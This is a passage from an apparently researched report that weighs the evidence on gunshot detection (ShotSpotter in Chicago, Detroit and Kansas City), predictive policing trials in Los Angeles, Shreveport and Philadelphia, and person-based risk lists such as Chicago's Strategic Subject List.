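All four confidence intervals, the ranges of effects that fit the data reasonably well, include zero. The Kansas City samples are too small to rule out even a large benefit. The data on Chicago's non-fatal shootings are more informative. If police would normally solve 10 in every 100 of these shootings, the most favourable end of the range is about 12. Small gains like this could matter, and VerBruggen says the margins of error in this research are often too wide to exclude small benefits that might justify the cost.

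Police and vendors usually cite arrests. Bettison has said he wouldn't have his current rate of solved cases without ShotSpotter, and police officials credit it with hundreds of search warrants and confiscated guns in 2025. SoundThinking counts 373 arrests in Detroit in 2024. Bettison has given two different totals for 2025, 78 and 256. But Kinsman and colleagues examined police records from the system's first two years and found that only 2 of 5,853 alerts led to an arrest, while 798 led to a recovered gun.

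The later figures cover a larger system, and they may include arrests that detectives made weeks later with the help of a shell casing. But even an accurate count of arrests after alerts would include some that police would have made anyway because a neighbour phoned. Kinsman and colleagues also looked at arrests for shootings overall and found no effect, according to University of Michigan STPP's *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims*, a brief that urged Detroit not to renew its contract.

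### Shootings

The sensors are small and police usually keep their locations secret, so they are unlikely to deter anyone by being seen. If they reduce shootings, it is probably because police respond more reliably and catch more shooters. Most studies have found no such reduction:

| City | Compared with | Confirmed gun crime or violence | 911 calls about gunfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas City | Matched streets | No significant change | 22% lower |
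| Chicago | Blends of other districts | No significant change | No significant change |
| St. Louis | Similar neighbourhoods | No significant change | About 30% lower |
| Cincinnati | Areas without sensors | Gun assaults 46% lower | 45% lower |

In the Kansas City study, the estimated effect of gunshot alerts on fatal shootings was a 1% reduction, with a confidence interval from a 26% reduction to a 31% increase. This is good evidence against a large effect but only weak evidence against a modest one.

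The fall in 911 calls could mean that people fired fewer shots, or that residents stopped phoning because they expected the microphones to alert police. In Kansas City, confirmed shootings barely changed while calls fell by a fifth, which suggests that residents changed their behaviour more than shooters did. But the margin of error is wide enough that shootings may have fallen just as much as calls. In Detroit, Kinsman and colleagues found that calls dropped by 47% after the first sensors went live and returned to their earlier level after about a year. To settle the question, researchers would need a count of gunfire that doesn't depend on residents or the new sensors.

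Supporters' best evidence comes from Cincinnati and Winston-Salem, North Carolina. In Winston-Salem, the Center for Crime Science and Violence Prevention found about 24% less violent gun crime and estimated that the system returned $15 to $25 for every dollar spent. Both cities put sensors in much smaller areas than Chicago did, and Connealy and colleagues suggest that the technology may work better when police concentrate it on a few violent places. That is plausible, but Kansas City and St. Louis also had small systems and saw no clear fall in confirmed violence.

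The result can depend heavily on the comparison group, as it did in Chicago. Before publishing their district-level study of the city, Connealy and colleagues compared individual streets. In that analysis, each phase of the rollout had on average about 16 more fatal shootings and 78 more non-fatal ones than its comparison streets. The microphones are unlikely to have caused this, since gun assaults and robberies in which nobody was shot also rose, and many of those involve no gunfire for a sensor to detect. More likely, the covered streets were becoming more violent for other reasons, which matching on their past had not captured. The district-level study found no such rise, but it had few comparable districts to use.

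*The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology*, by Davis et al., reports a somewhat more favourable result for Detroit. It compares neighbourhoods that got sensors in March 2021 with those that got them in October 2022. In the earlier group, violent crime fell by 6.5% and nonviolent crime rose by 8.5% relative to the later group. Neither change was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though both were at the looser 10% level. Davis et al. conclude that the technology reduces violent crime, but their evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, and anyone who accepts it should also accept the rise in nonviolent crime.

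Bettison reports that shootings on Detroit's east side fell by 56%. But homicides and shootings fell across the country in the same years, so the drop can't be credited to the sensors without a comparison group. Bettison also objects that one recent study, which he does not name, covers only the period before the full rollout, and it is reasonable to want evidence on the larger system.

The only randomised evidence comes from the Philadelphia pilot, where the sensors created much more police work but made no significant difference to confirmed shootings. With only 17 sensor sites and 17 comparison sites, the pilot was too small to detect a modest drop in violence. It also did not use ShotSpotter's sensors.

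### Wounded people and the 85 lives

The strongest argument for gunshot detection is that it could save someone who has been shot when nobody has called 911. An alert could bring an officer who drives the victim straight to a hospital in a patrol car. Even if such cases are rare, they could justify a system that does not reduce crime.

Goldenberg and colleagues (2019), as summarised by Piza and colleagues, studied 627 shootings in Camden, New Jersey. Police and ambulances arrived faster when the first notice was a gunshot alert. Police took the victim to hospital themselves in 36% of those cases, compared with 4% of cases that began with a 911 call, but deaths did not differ significantly.

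This is weaker evidence of no benefit than it may seem. If one victim in five dies, as in Kansas City's covered area, a study of 627 shootings divided equally between alerts and calls would have a good chance of detecting a benefit only if alerts cut the death rate from 20% to about 12% or lower. The two groups may also have differed from the start. If victims found through alerts had lain longer without help or had worse wounds, equal death rates could hide a benefit.

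Vendors have made much larger claims. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* credits the University of Chicago Crime Lab with an estimate that ShotSpotter saved about 85 gunshot victims a year in Chicago, mainly because help reached them faster. The area eventually covered by Chicago's full system had 1,268 fatal shootings between February 2017 and the end of 2019, or about 440 a year. If ShotSpotter saved another 85 people a year, it prevented roughly one in six of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred.

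Few of those 85 lives could belong to victims whom no resident reported. Of the 52 shootings with a victim in Durham, residents reported 50 and ShotSpotter detected half. Chicago's covered area had roughly 4,200 shootings with a victim each year. At Durham's rates, about 160 of them would go unreported, and the sensors would detect about 80 of those. Only some of those 80 victims would die without prompt help. Durham's two unreported shootings are a tiny sample, and Chicago residents may call less often. Still, most of the 85 would probably have to be people whom a neighbour also reported and whom a head start of a minute or two saved.

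That is possible for someone with a severed artery, but an effect this large should make fatal shootings fall and non-fatal ones rise, as more victims survive. The Kansas City estimates show no such shift, though they are too imprecise to rule out a reduction of one death in six. The Camden study might also miss a reduction of that size. The figure of 85 is therefore unproven, and the direct evidence from Camden does not support it.

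A much smaller benefit could still be worth the money. Chicago's system cost between $8.8 million and $12.3 million a year at advertised prices. If it prevented one in a hundred fatal shootings, an effect too small for any of these studies to detect, it would save four or five people a year at $2 million to $3 million each. But this calculation leaves out officers' time and any harm to people waiting for help elsewhere.

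### Slower help for everyone else

Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, studied those other people. Chicago put sensors in 12 of its 22 police districts between early 2017 and May 2018, a few districts at a time. This let them compare how response times changed in a district after its sensors went live with how they changed over the same months in districts without sensors. A citywide shortage of officers would affect both groups, so it would not explain a difference between them.

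For calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, and officers arrived 13% later. The chance that a call led to an arrest fell by 9%, or about 9 of every 100 arrests. The 2024 draft by Topper and Ferrazares put the dispatch delay at 23%, or about one minute, and the delay in arrival at about two minutes. It covers Priority 1 calls, which involve an immediate threat to life, injury or serious damage to property.

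Chicago dispatchers gave gunshot alerts the same top priority as burglaries in progress, so the two competed for the same patrol cars. The city sent officers to about 70 alerts a day. An average of more than three officers attended each alert, and they had to search within 25 metres of the reported spot, which took around 20 minutes. This added up to about 75 hours of police time a day.

City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) doubts that this could slow other responses much. In 2024 Chicago received 2,000 to 3,000 alerts a month without a matching 911 call, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 Priority 1 calls. But a small amount of extra work can cause long delays when officers are already busy. Suppose one patrol car is busy for a share *b* of its shift and calls arrive at random. In the simplest model of a queue,

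$$\text{average wait} \propto \frac{b}{1-b}$$

If the car is busy 80% of the time and its workload grows by 5%, it becomes busy 84% of the time and the average wait grows by 31%. A real district has many cars and its delays will differ, but the small share of work that comes from alerts doesn't by itself make a 22% delay implausible.

As this explanation predicts, Topper and Ferrazares found longer delays on days with fewer officers on duty and at times of day with more alerts. Police also responded more slowly to less urgent calls. They took nearly a minute longer to respond to medical emergencies, where ambulance crews sometimes wait for police to make the scene safe. Alerts that speed up help for gunshot victims may therefore delay it for other people, and a count of lives saved should include both effects.

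The study has two main weaknesses. Officers did not record an arrival time for about 45% of calls, so the dispatch result, which has no missing data, is more reliable than the arrival result. Chicago also opened new data centres in its police districts around the time it installed the sensors, so their effects are harder to separate. Even so, the study is the best evidence on how gunshot detection delays responses to other callers, because Chicago installed the sensors in stages and the delays were longer on short-staffed days.

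In Detroit, Davis et al. found no significant change in police travel time, even though gunshot-related calls for service, including alerts, rose by 322%. This does not clearly contradict the Chicago finding, because travel time starts when an officer sets off, and much of Chicago's delay came before that, while callers waited for a free officer.

### Chicago switches the sensors off

Chicago ended its ShotSpotter contract in September 2024, and the sensors were switched off. If alerts had been delaying responses to other calls, response times should have improved most in the places that lost the alerts. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* tested this with records for police beats, the small areas that patrol officers cover. In beats that previously had sensors, responses to Priority 1 calls unrelated to gunshots were an average of 4.2 minutes faster in the six months after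 the shutdown than in the six months before. Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had campaigned on ending the contract, cited the project's data as proof that the city was right to drop ShotSpotter.

City Journal objected that this compared a spring and summer with an autumn and winter. Chicago gets fewer urgent calls in cold weather, and the drop is likely to be largest in the violent areas that had sensors. The headline figure also ignored the improvement of about two minutes in beats that had never had sensors. The project has a second comparison that deals with the seasons by using January to September of 2024 and 2025:

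| Comparison | Beats that had sensors | Beats that never did | Extra improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before and after | 4.2 minutes faster | About 2.1 minutes faster | About 2.1 minutes |
| Same nine months, 2024 and 2025 | 2.36 minutes faster | 1.10 minutes faster | 1.26 minutes |

The most defensible estimate is therefore about a minute and a quarter. It is in the same direction as the two-minute delay that Topper and Ferrazares found when the sensors arrived, which makes both results more believable. But it is still uncertain because crime was falling. Calls could fall further in beats with more crime, so waits there might have shortened more than elsewhere even if the sensors had stayed on. City Journal adds that Chicago's records of response times are unreliable.

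The project also left out gunshot calls, which makes sense for a study of delays to other emergencies. Its result therefore cannot show whether police now reach shootings later. Average 911 response times also exclude victims whom nobody reports.

The crime figures are less useful. In beats that had lost their sensors, violent crime fell by 11% and homicides by 32% between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025. This counts against predictions that violence would surge without ShotSpotter. But murders had fallen by nearly half over four years both in Chicago and nationally, and the city was expanding its violence prevention programmes, so homicides might have fallen as much or more with the sensors on.

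A sound study of the shutdown would use several years of monthly data from before and after it, and would first check that beats with and without sensors had followed similar trends before the shutdown. It would account for the number of calls and officers on duty, and focus on dispatch times, which Chicago records more completely than arrivals. Beats just inside and just outside the old boundary would make a fairer comparison than the whole city, because their crime and policing are more alike. To study survival, researchers would need hospital and medical examiner records showing how many gunshot victims died and how long each victim took to reach a surgeon. The survival analysis would take the longest, because only about a fifth of Chicago's shootings happened outside the covered area, leaving fewer cases for comparison.

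A city that is still deciding could learn more by running a trial in which microphones stay on everywhere but police receive alerts only in some areas, chosen at random and changed every few weeks. Because the sensors would pick up the same kinds of bangs in areas with and without alerts, researchers could compare casings found, cases solved, deaths and delays to other calls. The city would be withholding alerts that might save someone, which is a serious objection where police already rely on the system. The objection is weaker in a city that is about to switch the sensors off altogether or can't yet afford to cover every neighbourhood.

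## Does predicting where crime will happen prevent it?

Police use place-based prediction to try to have an officer on the right block before a crime happens. In two of the areas where researchers have tested it, Los Angeles and Kent, the software forecast crime better than police analysts did. But none of the three main field trials shows convincingly that patrols guided by a forecast prevent more crime than ordinary patrols of known trouble spots.

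Those ordinary patrols are hard to improve on. Crime is so concentrated that half of Seattle's reported crime over 14 years happened on 4.5% of its blocks, according to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023). Police have long sent extra patrols to such places, a practice called hot spots policing. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) cites a review in which 80% of these programmes reported noteworthy falls in crime and disorder. A forecast is therefore worth buying only if it improves on a map of past crimes.

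### Crime as an earthquake

PredPol, the best-known product, uses a model adapted from earthquake science. A large earthquake makes further ones nearby more likely for a while. Burglary follows a similar pattern, because burglars often return to an area where they have already stolen something.

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe how it works. The software divides a city into boxes 150 metres on a side and calculates a crime rate for each:

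$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i^n < t} \theta\,\omega\,e^{-\omega\,(t - t_i^n)}$$

Here *λₙ(t)* is the predicted rate of crime in box *n* at time *t*, and *μₙ* is the box's constant background rate. The sum adds a temporary rise for each earlier crime *i* in the box, which occurred at time *tᵢⁿ*. Each crime sets off an average of *θ* further crimes, and *ω* determines how quickly the rise fades.

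If a box has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day (one every 50 days), *θ* is 0.1 and *ω* is 0.2 per day, then a burglary immediately doubles the expected rate to 0.04. Half of the increase is gone after three and a half days, and after two weeks the rate is about 0.021.

Nobody can observe which crimes are "aftershocks", so the software has to estimate this. It starts with a guess at *μ*, *θ* and *ω*, and calculates how likely each crime is to have followed from an earlier one. It then uses those probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the values barely change. In Los Angeles, it did this at 4 a.m. every day using the previous 365 days of crime reports, then put the 20 boxes with the highest rates on a map for officers.

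The formula has no term for police patrols, so the model can't distinguish a street with a lot of crime from one where officers record a lot of crime because they patrol it more.

### Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and colleagues first compared the algorithm's accuracy with that of a police crime analyst. Each day, both chose the same number of boxes. In Kent, England, officers saw neither set. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, officers received one of the two sets, chosen at random, and the researchers measured each set's accuracy on the days when officers did not receive it.

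| Area | Crimes inside the algorithm's boxes | Crimes inside the analyst's boxes | Expected from random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts did. It also saved labour, since the analysts in Los Angeles spent up to two hours a day choosing boxes and the one in Kent spent three to four.

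However, the analysts may have been easy to beat. Those in Los Angeles mostly put boxes where crimes had just happened, and only 27% of the Southwest analyst's boxes appeared again the next day, compared with 97% of the algorithm's. After a month, 62% of the algorithm's boxes were still there. Much of its advantage may have come from identifying blocks that always have a lot of crime, which a simple map of the past year would also show. In these trials, Mohler and colleagues compared the algorithm's accuracy with that of maps covering the last three and seven days, but not the whole year, although they cite earlier research in which similar models beat long-term maps.

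To test whether the forecasts reduced crime, researchers ran a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions over a total of 510 days. A random draw each day decided whether the boxes on officers' maps, which marked where crime was predicted, came from the algorithm or an analyst. Officers didn't know there were two kinds, and were told to "get in the box" whenever they had time. The researchers reported a 7.4% reduction in burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, or about 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division.

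But instead of the two kinds of day, this figure compares days when officers spent many minutes in the algorithm's boxes with days when they spent few, and nobody randomised the minutes. Officers have less time for the boxes when they are busy answering calls, and they are busier when there is more crime. Crime would therefore tend to be lower on days with more box patrols even if the patrols prevented nothing.

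The trial's totals allow the randomised comparison:

| Division | Crimes per day with the algorithm's boxes | Crimes per day with the analyst's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| North Hollywood | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Southwest | 8.4 | 8.4 |

Crime was about 1% lower on days when the algorithm was used. With this number of days, chance alone could easily produce a 3% difference in either direction, so the trial neither shows nor rules out a small benefit.

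The algorithm's patrols did not do significantly better than the analysts', although CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's online guide to crime programmes, reports that they did. The link between patrol minutes and crime was statistically significant for the algorithm's boxes and not for the analysts', but the difference between the two links is smaller than its margin of error.

Five of the paper's seven authors disclosed ties to PredPol. George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham co-founded the company, and three others sat on its advisory board. But the paper includes the daily totals that make this check possible.

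### Shreveport and Philadelphia

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built a model that used past crimes, juvenile arrests, calls about disorder and the time of year to estimate the chance of a property crime in each 400-foot square over the next month. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014), by the US research organisation RAND, covers a seven-month trial in six districts. Three randomly chosen districts sent overtime patrols to squares where the model predicted crime. The other three sent overtime patrols to places with recent clusters of crime.

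Property crime fell in both groups compared with the same months a year earlier, and the difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance. The forecast may have added little, because the predicted squares barely changed from month to month. Officers looking at a new map told the researchers they already knew where the hot spots were.

The trial was also not carried out as planned. Commanders never held the planned monthly meetings to agree on tactics, and the hours officers spent on the programme fell by more than 60%. In the first four months, while effort was high, crime in two of the districts fell by 35% relative to their comparison districts. RAND considers this drop worth further study, but the researchers found it only after dividing the data in several ways, and crime in those districts rose again by the end of the trial.

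Philadelphia's trial tested different ways of patrolling predicted places. It used HunchLab, a program that combines past crimes with features such as bus stops, schools, vacant houses and household income. Ratcliffe and colleagues randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. Each day, HunchLab chose three boxes in every district for one eight-hour shift, but police in the control group had no access to the forecasts:

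| Group | What police did | Property crime compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Officers heard about the boxes at roll call | 11% higher |
| Unmarked car | Officers in an unmarked car, often in plain clothes, patrolled the boxes | 13% higher |
| Marked car | Uniformed officers in a marked car patrolled the boxes | 31% lower |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The effect of marked cars could plausibly have been anywhere from 73% less crime to 78% more. A second phase tested the same tactics against violent crime and found no reduction from marked cars, but the chosen areas had so little violence that this result is almost no evidence either way.

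If marked cars did reduce property crime, the reduction may have come from the patrols and not the forecasts. All three groups had the forecasts, but crime appeared to fall only where police also sent a marked car. Police didn't send marked cars to places chosen in another way, so the trial can't show whether HunchLab picked better places than an experienced sergeant would. To isolate the effect of the forecasts, a trial has to use the same patrols in both groups and change only how police choose the places. The trials in Los Angeles and Shreveport came closer to this, and neither showed a clear difference.

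### Too few crimes to count

A 31% fall in crime would matter to any police chief, but a trial covering most of a large city couldn't confirm it because very little crime happens in any three blocks during one shift.

In the control districts, at least one property crime occurred inside the boxes on about 15 of 450 district-days (five districts for 90 days), compared with about 6 in the districts with marked cars. This 60% fall is larger than the 31% because the latter also includes crime in the blocks around the boxes. But a count that averages 15 often varies between 11 and 19 by chance. If patrols had cut the count from 15 to 10, the difference would have been no larger than chance usually produces between two such counts.

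Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, calculated that the trial's statistical power to detect a real 60% fall was only 14%. They then worked out how much various changes would have helped. (The title refers to Pope Francis's visit to the city in September 2015, without which the police might have let the property crime phase run for longer.)

| Design | Chance of detecting a 60% fall |
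|---|---|
| The trial as it was | 14% |
| Twice as many days | 14% |
| Marked cars in 15 districts instead of 5 | 24% |
| A city the size of London, with 23 districts in each group | 32% |
| Boxes 15 times larger | 85% |

Extra days barely help because districts differ, and a longer trial in the same ten doesn't average out those differences. A second method, which used the trial's daily records, gave somewhat higher figures, but there too only larger boxes would raise statistical power to an acceptable level.

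Taylor and Ratcliffe generously assume that a patrol car would be just as effective in a much larger area. Larger areas would also put more residents under police attention and be less precise than vendors advertise. Shreveport's trial could also have missed a real effect, because property crime would have had to fall by about 30% for the researchers to have a good chance of detecting the drop.

These trials are therefore weak evidence that forecasts don't work. But the small number of crimes inside the boxes also limits how much good a forecast can do. Even if the whole 60% fall in Philadelphia was real, it meant about nine fewer days with a property crime inside the boxes, across five districts in three months. Achieving that took a dedicated car in each district for eight hours a day.

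### Fewer than one in two hundred

The Markup, a US news organisation, compared forecasts by PredPol (later renamed Geolitica) for Plainfield, New Jersey, with police crime reports from February to December 2018. It had found the forecasts on an unsecured server. It counted a forecast as correct if a crime of the predicted type occurred in the predicted box during the predicted shift. It left out boxes that officers had visited, since a patrol might have prevented the crime.

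Wired's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that fewer than 100 of 23,631 forecasts matched a reported crime, a success rate of less than 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

The success rate could not have been high, because Geolitica made 80 forecasts a day and Plainfield recorded only about one crime a day of the types it predicted. If each of those 336 crimes had matched a different forecast, the rate would have been only about 1.4%. The algorithm that beat the analyst in Los Angeles had a similarly low rate, with a crime in about 1% of its boxes per shift.

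The share of crimes that the boxes predicted is a more informative measure. In Plainfield it was 10% (34 of 336). The Markup calls this slightly better than throwing darts at a map, which seems fair for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault. The robbery and assault boxes covered at most about 2% of Plainfield's roughly six square miles at any moment, but they predicted 14% of those crimes (20 of 139). The burglary boxes covered up to 4% of the city and predicted 7% of burglaries (8 of 116), and with so few cases that could be luck.

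Random predictions are a low standard for comparison because officers don't patrol at random. Elgin, Illinois, used the software and then dropped it. Its police chief, Ana Lalley, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience.

The count leaves out unreported crimes, and only 41% of victims of violent crime in the United States went to the police, according to a 2019 government report. The count also can't show whether the forecasts would have prevented crime, because Plainfield's police bought the software but hardly ever used it to direct patrols.

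### When patrols create the records

Crime enters police records only if somebody reports it or an officer comes across it, and officers come across more of it where they spend more time. If software sends officers to a street because of past records there, they may create new records, and the software may then send them back. Earthquake data don't have this problem, because instruments register earthquakes wherever the scientists are.

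The R Street Institute and *FairSense* (2025), a paper on how unfairness in software develops over time, describe a simulation in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran drug arrest records from Oakland, California, through an algorithm like PredPol's. The algorithm would have concentrated patrols in mostly Black neighbourhoods, where police had already made many of their drug arrests. The simulation shows that a forecast can reproduce past enforcement. This finding is less relevant to burglary, because victims report burglaries, whereas drug arrests depend heavily on where police look.

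Ensign and Friedler (2017) prove in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that feedback loops in predictive policing can run out of control. Their model works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each neighbourhood. Each day, police draw a ball, send an officer to the matching neighbourhood, and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

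Suppose the urn starts with six balls for Northside and four for Southside, and officers discover a crime on half of the days they spend in either place. The neighbourhoods have equal crime, so an accurate system would send patrols equally to both. But over the next 20 days, officers on average spend 12 days in Northside and find 6 crimes, and spend 8 days in Southside and find 4. The urn now holds 12 balls for Northside and 8 for Southside, so Northside still gets 60% of the patrols, and the early imbalance does not tend to correct itself.

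A small real difference in crime makes the problem worse. Suppose officers discover a crime on 60% of the days they patrol Northside and 50% of the days they patrol Southside. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each month's patrols are divided in proportion to the previous month's discoveries. Starting from an equal split, Northside gets 55% of patrols after one month, 59% after two and 90% after a year, although it has only a fifth more crime. In the urn model, this happens more slowly because old balls stay in, but Northside's share still approaches 100%.

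Ensign and Friedler also show that reports from residents weaken the loop but don't remove it. If residents supplied half of each month's records and reported crime in proportion to how much occurred, Northside's share of patrols would settle at about 59%, compared with its 55% share of crime.

Police can correct the feedback loop by adjusting their records for how often they patrolled each area. After a year, 90 of every 100 patrol days are in Northside and produce 54 discoveries, while the 10 in Southside produce 5. The raw records therefore show about eleven times as much crime in Northside. Dividing discoveries by patrol days restores the true rates of 60% and 50%. Ensign and Friedler's correction has the same effect. It discards some of the crimes discovered in heavily patrolled places before the data reach the software, so a police department could use it without access to the vendor's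 code.

The correction requires good records of where officers went. When The Markup requested these for an earlier investigation of Geolitica's customers, only one department supplied enough to be useful. Departments could also exclude drug offences and other crimes that police mostly discover themselves from the data used to make forecasts. That would weaken the feedback loop, but the forecasts would still reflect which residents call the police.

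### Has the loop happened?

The Markup's earlier investigation covered 38 places and found that Geolitica sent officers disproportionately to neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and low-income residents. This pattern alone doesn't prove a feedback loop, because it could also come from real differences in crime or in how often residents report it. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. If a police car deters burglars, there are fewer burglaries to record and the box drops down the list, which is the opposite of what happens in the urn model.

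The main counter-evidence comes from Los Angeles, where researchers from the trial later examined arrests by race. They found no significant difference in the racial and ethnic mix of people arrested between the algorithm's days and the analysts' days. Police made more arrests inside the algorithm's boxes, but the number of arrests relative to the amount of crime there was no higher.

This finding eases the concern that the algorithm would immediately lead to more biased arrests than human analysts did. It can't show that either method was fair, since both relied on the same police records. The trial also couldn't detect a feedback loop, because such loops build up over months, while the trial switched between methods from day to day, and any records distorted by one method would also have fed into the other's forecasts.

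Recent research hasn't filled this gap. *FairSense* and *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which models Baltimore, both use simulations. Simulations can show when a feedback loop could develop, but their results depend on assumptions about how many crimes officers discover. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) notes that there is still little research on the accuracy of predictive maps, and that any fall in crime depends on how police use the maps.

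The R Street Institute cites a 2024 review that screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found only six randomised field studies that checked whether crime had moved elsewhere. The institute is more hopeful about risk terrain modelling, an openly published method that maps features such as liquor stores and vacant properties. Several cities reduced crime after using it to choose places for tailored measures. But those measures may have worked because they suited the places, so the results don't show how much the forecast contributed.

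### What happened to the products

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, after the police department's inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. PredPol's maker renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to a similar product of its own. SoundThinking told The Markup that it hadn't bought the code for Geolitica's forecasts, so the Plainfield results don't apply directly to what SoundThinking sells now.

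SoundThinking, then called ShotSpotter, bought HunchLab in 2018 and renamed it ShotSpotter Missions. The closest thing to a field trial of SoundThinking's forecasting software is therefore the Philadelphia experiment with HunchLab, which was too small to show whether the patrols worked and did not test the forecasts themselves.

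## What happens when software flags people as dangerous?

A wrong forecast about a person can do more harm than one about a place, because police may keep returning to that person's home for years. Evaluators have found no convincing evidence that person-based prediction reduced violence in Chicago, Los Angeles or Pasco County, Florida. The best case for such predictions comes from a Chicago trial that offered men at high risk a job and therapy instead of police attention.

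### How a score is built

The software uses police records to count such things as a person's arrests, the times they have been a victim, and the people arrested alongside them. It gives each count a weight and produces a score or tier for the person. Police then act on the people ranked highest.

Operation LASER in Los Angeles used arithmetic that an officer could do by hand. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) sets out the points in force from 2017:

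| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 |
| On parole or probation | 5 |
| Each arrest for a violent crime in the last two years | 5 |
| Each incident involving a gun in the last two years | 5 |
| Each "quality police contact" in the last two years | 1 |

A gang member on parole with two violent-crime arrests, one gun incident and three police contacts would score 5 + 5 + 10 + 5 + 3 = 28. Each police area listed the 12 people with the most points. Because contacts added points, a stop prompted by the list could help keep someone on it. This resembles the feedback loops in place-based prediction.

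Chicago's first model, from 2013, relied on social ties. Upturn's *What is the system trying to predict?* traces the idea to research by the sociologist Andrew Papachristos, who did not help create the list. A man had a first-degree link if police had arrested him with someone who later became a murder victim, and a second-degree link if they had arrested him with someone who had a first-degree link. To estimate his risk of being murdered, the model counted both kinds of link over five years and gave recent ones more weight.

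*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), an evaluation by RAND researchers, explains that the estimated risk rose more and more steeply with each extra link. A few people's risk was estimated at thousands of times that of the general public, probably because of the shape of the curve and not because they were in that much danger. The developers therefore capped the scores at "500+".

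### A good ranking can be wrong about most people

Saunders and colleagues also counted murders in Chicago during the year after police received the list. The second row covers people with at least one first- or second-degree link to a murder victim:

| Group | People | Murder victims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Linked to a murder victim, not on the list | 17,754 | 64 | 0.36% |
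| Other people with an arrest record | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% |
| No criminal record | Almost 2 million | 85 | Less than 0.005% |

The model ranked people roughly in order of risk. Those on the list were murdered at about 50 times the average rate for the whole city, although three deaths are too few to measure this precisely. But only three of the 426 people on the list were murdered, a precision of 0.7%, and the list included three of the city's 405 murder victims, a sensitivity of 0.7%.

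Murder is a harsh test because it is so rare. Precision rises to 6.8% (29 of 426) when the count includes anyone who was shot or arrested for a shooting, but the other 93% had no recorded involvement. The developers later reported that 29% of the top 400 people on an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would be a remarkable result for such a rare event, even though most of those 400 people weren't involved.

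The scores may still have been calculated correctly. A 1% annual risk of being murdered is very high by ordinary standards, but someone facing it will almost certainly survive the year. The rarity of murder also limits what a list can achieve. If police had prevented every murder of someone on Chicago's list, the city would have had 402 murders instead of 405.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

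Chicago police wanted to focus limited resources on the people most likely to shoot someone or be shot. In March 2013, headquarters sent district commanders a list of 426 names. It was meant to include the 20 highest-scoring people in each district and everyone with a score of 500 or more, but police staff changed the list after reviewing it, so it didn't contain exactly the highest scorers.

Commanders received almost no instruction on what to do next. In 7 of the 22 districts, they sent officers to contact people on the list, usually at home. In 10, they asked officers to approach anyone on the list they noticed, and in the other 5 they did some of both. Most of the commanders' presentations at the department's performance meetings did not mention the list. When senior officers gave advice, it included finding ways to detain people for longer. Only one district had a formal preventive programme,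 in which the commander visited people with a representative of a charity that helps former offenders. The researchers wondered whether the other districts' efforts amounted to a prevention strategy.

The police refused to choose names at random, so Saunders and colleagues built a comparison group from people who had links to murder victims but weren't on the list. They gave more weight to those who resembled list members in age, arrests, past victimization and other characteristics. After this weighting, the 17,754 people in the comparison group provided about as much information as 273 equally weighted people. List members still had somewhat higher risk scores, which the researchers adjusted for.

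The researchers found no sign that the list protected anyone. People on it had an estimated 20% lower risk of being shot, but the margin of error runs from 63% lower to 75% higher, which rules out little besides a dramatic benefit. After the list was introduced, murders across the city fell by about four a month, but the decline had already begun. The same method also found drops when the researchers pretended the list had started in any of the six months before it did.

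People on the list were about 50% more likely than the comparison group to have an officer record a contact with them, though officers may just have written up more of their encounters. They were also 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. But that figure is based on only nine arrests, against five in the matched group, and it was the only statistically significant result among the five outcomes tested, so it could be due to chance.

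If the effect was real, the most likely reason is that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting, an explanation the police themselves gave. This could have helped them catch more of the people responsible. It could also have led them to suspect people because they were on the list, and an arrest doesn't show which happened. Police attention may also have provoked more shootings. The researchers thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out, because the date of the shooting was missing for four of the nine arrests.

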